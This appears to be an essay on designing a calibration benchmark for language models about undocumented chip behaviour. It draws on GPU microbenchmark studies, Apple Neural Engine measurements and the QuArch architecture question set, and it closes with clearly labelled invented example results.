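The type and number of instructions never change, so the delay must come from the choice of registers. Huerta and colleagues attribute it to the core storing its registers in separate banks. Instructions that need several values from the same bank can delay each other.

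A tester can ask a model how many cycles the sequence takes with registers 18 and 20, then check the reply against the clock measurement, which is 7. A question about why it takes 7 cycles is harder to grade, because the explanation is an inference from the timings.

Such inferences can go well beyond the data. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (Jarmusch, Graddon and Chandrasekaran, 2025) timed chains of high-precision instructions, each of which needs the previous one's result. An instruction took about 64 cycles on a consumer GPU and 8 on a data-center GPU. Each processing block of the consumer chip has only two units for this arithmetic, compared with 64 in the data-center chip. The researchers suggest that the two units are there only so that the chip accepts the instructions, and that other units are meant to do the calculation. The timings show that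 the instructions are slow on the consumer chip, but not what NVIDIA intended.

Reading the clock also takes time. Jarmusch and colleagues measured 1 cycle on the consumer chip and 2 on the other with nothing between the two readings. Anyone writing an answer key for short sequences therefore has to state whether its figures include this overhead.

### How reliable the measurements are

*MT4G* (Vanecek, Mußbacher and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that runs more than 50 microbenchmarks and interprets the results automatically. One of them finds the size of a cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of data. It reads through larger and larger lists in which each entry gives the location of the next. Reads slow down once the list no longer fits in the cache, and a statistical test finds the size at which this happens.

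The researchers checked the tool on seven NVIDIA and three AMD GPUs, comparing its results with official documents, published papers or, where neither existed, earlier generations of hardware. Properties with exact values, such as the number of bytes a cache stores as one unit, always matched the references. Continuous quantities differed somewhat, and one measured bandwidth was 20% below the reported figure. The known values serve as seed questions, which test the tool before it measures undocumented properties.

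MT4G can also flag a result as inconclusive. It can test one kind of NVIDIA cache only up to 64 KiB, so when it finds no limit below that size, it reports 64 KiB with zero confidence. Three other benchmarks failed on one GPU each. Vanecek and colleagues describe these failures as missing results rather than wrong ones, but they also report that one of the benchmarks sometimes wrongly indicated that two caches were physically the same. A tester should therefore repeat important measurements by a different method.

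Measurements don't always agree with the manufacturer's documents. *WINIC* (Rühl, Hager and colleagues, 2026) timed individual instructions on four processors and compared the results with other tools and with manufacturers' guides. Between 71% and 99% of the results matched to within 10%, depending on the comparison. For latency, the time an instruction takes to produce its result, 82% of the measurements matched AMD's own guide to its Zen 4 processors.

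A question about an instruction's latency can have more than one right answer unless it names the input. On NVIDIA's Grace processor, an instruction that calculates a × b + c takes 4 cycles from the arrival of a or b, but only 2 from the arrival of c. An existing performance model used 4 and predicted that a certain loop would take 4 cycles per pass, but the chip took 2. On the Intel and AMD processors, about 40% of the instruction types had latencies that differed by input.

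### Three core counts for one engine

Apple advertises the M1's Neural Engine as having 16 cores. The compiler, which translates a neural network into instructions for the engine, uses a count of 4 to divide the work and estimate the resources it will need. Bryngelson, who found the 4 in a hardware table that the compiler reads, treats it as a different quantity from the advertised 16. The two figures don't conflict, but "How many cores does the M1's Neural Engine have?" is a bad test question unless it specifies which count.

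Even a question about the compiler's count needs care. When Bryngelson recorded the compiler on an M1, it was calculating costs for 8 active engines. The guide describes this figure as internal to the cost model. Another possible explanation is that the machine was an M1 Max, for which the guide gives a count of 8. The guide's record of evidence, *Appendix E. Provenance*, lists an M1 Max among the machines used for these chapters.

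The timing evidence for four cores is weaker than it looks. Throughput rose from 3.8 to 15.4 billion multiply-and-add operations per second as the test grew from one output channel to four, and Bryngelson reads this as one core per channel. But a fixed overhead determined how long each run took, so four times the work per run would give about four times the throughput regardless of how many cores shared it. The engine's firmware, its built-in control software, is better evidence because it switches power to four separate compute units.

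### What the speed figures measure

Apple advertises 38 TOPS (trillion operations per second) for the M4's Neural Engine. In *Inside the M4 Apple Neural Engine, Part 2*, the developer maderix measured a peak of 19 TOPS with 16-bit numbers. According to maderix, Apple's figure is twice as high because it follows an industry convention of counting 8-bit operations at double the 16-bit rate. But maderix found almost no difference in speed between the two formats, and concluded that the engine does not run 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast.

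Later evidence suggests the opposite. *ANE Training*, the documentation of a project that trains neural networks on the engine, reports 18.6 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 35.1 trillion with 8-bit numbers on an M4. The 8-bit rate is 1.88 times the 16-bit rate and 92% of Apple's figure.

The two tests probably differed in which numbers they stored in 8 bits. A network multiplies its weights, which it learned in training, by activations, which it calculates from each input. According to maderix, the speedup was missing because the engine converts 8-bit weights back to 16 bits before calculating. *ANE Training* used 8 bits for both weights and activations, and Apple's *Quantization Overview* says that the M4 has a faster path for that combination. The measurement by maderix may well be sound, but the conclusion about the whole chip was too broad, because a failed attempt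 to use a feature shows only that one method didn't work.

Bryngelson writes in the first chapter that 8-bit arithmetic "doubles the lanes" on the M1, from about 16 results per cycle to 32, and explains in a later chapter that this doubling comes from the compiler's model of the chip. The 8-bit setting available to programmers compresses only the weights and does not use the doubled path. Bryngelson's account doesn't contradict that of maderix, who timed a different chip. Both report that compressing weights alone does not speed up arithmetic.

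The lane figure also needs a clearer definition before anyone uses it in an answer key. At one billion cycles per second, 16 multiply-and-adds per cycle, each counted as two operations, would give 0.032 trillion operations per second. The guide describes the lane count as consistent with a measured speed of about 12 trillion, which is 375 times as much. Either each "result" involves hundreds of multiplications, or the number means something else.

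Even the M1's measured top speed depends on the method. Bryngelson reports 4.8 trillion operations per second for large matrix multiplications, about 7 trillion for a large convolution (the main operation in image-recognition networks), and about 12 trillion after subtracting the overhead of starting each run.

| Claims | Chips | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|
| 16 cores; 4 cores | M1 | Definition of a core |
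| 38 trillion; 19 trillion operations per second | M4 | 8-bit or 16-bit numbers |
| No 8-bit gain; 1.88 times as fast | M4 | Probably method, but the general conclusions conflict |
| Doubled 8-bit lanes; no 8-bit gain | M1; M4 | Different chips, and a compiler model against a timed run |
| 4.8, 7 and 12 trillion operations per second | M1 | Method |
| 2 MB; about 32 MB of fast memory | M1; M4 | Different chips and definitions |

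In the last row, Bryngelson's 2 MB is the largest single block of data that stays on the chip, while maderix's 32 MB is the total size of all three matrices in a multiplication. The 32 MB figure is also rough, because speed fell somewhere between 24 MB and 96 MB and maderix chose a value within that range.

### From marks of evidence to grades of certainty

Bryngelson labels each substantive claim with one of three marks. A *measured* claim comes from direct observation of a chip, mainly the M1 and M5. A *decompile-derived* claim comes from Apple's software, which Bryngelson converted into a form people can read. A *predicted* claim is inferred from a model or a table and has not been confirmed on any chip.

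The guide also counts an advertised capability only once a program using it has compiled and run. Three-dimensional convolution prompted this rule. The hardware table lists it and the compiler's input language recognizes it, but every attempt to compile it for the engine failed. Apple's approved software route might still reach the feature, which the guide lists as an open question. The answer key should therefore say "does not run by the direct route" rather than "the chip can't do it".

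These marks describe the kind of evidence, not the probability that a claim is true. Predictions have done well so far: all ten that Bryngelson checked on the M5 were correct. But a method that is right 74% of the time would get ten out of ten about 5% of the time, even if the predictions were independent. A "measured" mark can cover an interpretation as well as a reading, as the core count shows.

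An answer key can start with the marks and add the maker's statements, a separate grade for repeated measurements, and a category for questions outsiders can't answer.

| Grade | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Documented | The maker states it clearly | Apple sells the M1's engine as 16-core |
| Confirmed | A second person or method repeats the measurement | 7 cycles with registers 18 and 20, once the tester has repeated it |
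| Measured once | One person observed it on a named chip | About 12 trillion operations per second on the M1, after subtracting overhead |
| Read from software | It appears in code or a table, but nobody has run it | Doubled 8-bit lanes on the M1 |
| Predicted | Someone inferred it for an untested chip | The cost model for a 64-core version of the engine |
| Unknowable | No outside experiment can reveal it | The order in which the engine rounds partial sums |

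The main calibration score should use only the first three grades, so that errors in the answer key don't make a good model look overconfident. The tester can set aside the questions whose answers rest on software or prediction. Once somebody settles one by measurement, the tester can score the model's earlier confidence as a forecast.

Unknowable questions ask either for a fact that is not public or for something that does not exist. Bryngelson reports that the engine gives identical results whatever the rounding order, so only Apple's circuit design would show which order it uses, and a good reply would say that this is not public. If a question asks for the engine's numbered list of error codes, the reply should say that there is no such list, because the software does not store one.

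### What existing tests cover

The largest relevant test is QuArch, a set of 2,671 questions on computer architecture (Prakash, Cheng and colleagues, *QUARCH*, 2026). Of these, 1,547 are multiple-choice questions that language models wrote from public technical material and experts checked. The other 1,124 need a free-text answer and come from university exams, competitions and an open submission site.

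Ten leading models, mostly from 2025, answered 84% to 91% of the recall questions correctly, but only 34% to 73% of those that require analysis, design or implementation. These scores don't show how much the models know about undocumented chips, because the recall questions come from published sources and reviewers removed any that lacked a definitive answer or were too narrow. One weakness that Prakash and colleagues found matters for writing new questions. When a question left out a standard convention, such as how a computer numbers its memory locations, models sometimes assumed an unusual one, but they could succeed when the question stated the standard one.

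QuArch also shows how far graders agree. A language model graded 925 free-text answers and reached the same verdict as the experts on 89.4%. Pairs of experts agreed on 90.9%. (The paper's introduction gives 85.5% and 90.8%, but the detailed counts support the higher figures.)

That level of agreement is good enough for ranking models but can distort measurements of calibration. The automatic grader accepted 453 of the 504 answers that experts considered right, and 47 of the 421 that they considered wrong. With these error rates, a model that is right 80% of the time would appear to be right 74% of the time. Questions with short numerical answers avoid most of this problem.

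QuArch mainly reports accuracy rather than confidence, and the microbenchmark studies don't test language models. None of these works tests calibration on undocumented hardware, so how well models know their limits there remains open.

### Building the test

A small team with a few chips could run such a test. The steps below use the Neural Engine, but they would work for any hardware the tester can measure.

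1. **List the kinds of fact.** For the engine, these include counts and sizes, speeds, numerical limits, and whether an operation runs at all. Explanations of why something happens belong in a separate list, since a measurement rarely settles them.

2. **Write questions of each type.** A documented question might ask for the advertised number of cores. One based on a published measurement might ask above what value a certain data-copying operation on the M1 turns finite numbers into infinity (4,094, according to Bryngelson). The unknowable questions should look like the others, so that their wording doesn't give them away.

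3. **Measure some answers privately.** Bryngelson's guide has been public since June 2026, so newer models may have trained on it. It reports that the time for one kind of convolution jumps from 20 to 61 microseconds per layer between 192 and 256 output channels. A tester could find exactly where the jump comes and keep the result private. Each measurement needs several runs, preferably on two machines, and a tolerance chosen in advance. On the M1, a burst of failed compilations made an unrelated one take minutes instead of 120 milliseconds, so a single timing can be badly wrong.

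4. **Fix the chip and the software.** Bryngelson's measurements used version 9.509.0 of Apple's engine compiler, and the guide warns that a macOS update can break the direct route. ANEForge, a tool for programming the engine directly in Python, has a public dataset of measurements that lists the chip, the macOS build, the tool version and whether the machine was running on battery. A dated answer key should store the same details, and the question should state those that affect the answer.

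5. **Ask for an answer, a probability and a decision.** The model gives its best answer and the probability that it is right, then says whether it would submit the answer or decline. It has to give a best answer even when it declines, so that the tester can score its confidence on every answerable question. The prompt states the penalty for a wrong submission, and the model has no search tools.

6. **Score each grade separately.** For answerable questions, the tester compares confidence with accuracy and calculates the Brier score and AUROC within each grade. Unknowable questions have no right answer to compare with, so the tester reports how often the model declined or explained that nobody outside the company can know.

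7. **Group related questions.** Five questions about 8-bit arithmetic may all depend on the same misunderstanding. The tester records the chip, the topic and the source of each question, and widens the margins of error to allow for the overlap.

To test the wording in step 2, two engineers who know the hardware should read each question without seeing the answer and say what they think it means. If one would give the advertised core count and the other the compiler's count, the question needs rewriting.

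### What the results would mean

The figures below are invented. Four models each answer 80 documented questions, 40 based on published measurements and 40 on private ones. They also get 20 unknowable questions. Each cell, except in the last column, gives average confidence, then accuracy. For simplicity, each model states the same confidence for every question of a given type.

| Invented results | Documented | Published measurements | Private measurements | Unknowable questions declined |
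|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model W | 90%, 90% | 70%, 70% | 50%, 50% | 90% |
| Model X | 90%, 90% | 90%, 70% | 90%, 50% | 15% |
| Model Y | 75%, 90% | 75%, 70% | 75%, 50% | 40% |
| Model Z | 90%, 90% | 85%, 85% | 85%, 50% | 20% |

Model W's confidence falls as its accuracy falls. A hardware engineer could act on the answers it gives with 90% confidence and check the rest by measurement. Model X matches W on documented questions, but its confidence stays just as high where half of its answers are wrong, and it gives answers to most of the questions that nobody outside Apple could answer.

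Model Y is too cautious on documented facts and overconfident on private measurements. These errors cancel out over all 160 answerable questions, where its confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the tester must score each grade separately to find them. The overall Brier scores differ, at 0.16 for W, 0.19 for Y and 0.21 for X, but they don't show which grades the difference comes from.

Model Z seems to have learned the published measurements without learning to judge new ones. However, the private questions might be harder. The tester can check this with a model whose training ended before June 2026. If that model also does much worse on the private questions than on those taken from Bryngelson's guide, the gap is probably due to harder questions rather than memorized answers.

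The last column can mislead on its own because a model that declined every question would score 100%. The tester therefore also has to report how often each model declined the documented questions.

A test of this size can detect only large gaps on private measurements. With 40 unrelated questions and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points. If the questions come in groups of four with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the standard error rises to 11 points. Model X's gap of 40 points would still be detectable, but a gap of 10 could easily be due to chance. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take about 190 grouped questions. A tester with limited time would do better to measure 100 unrelated properties, which would give the same precision.
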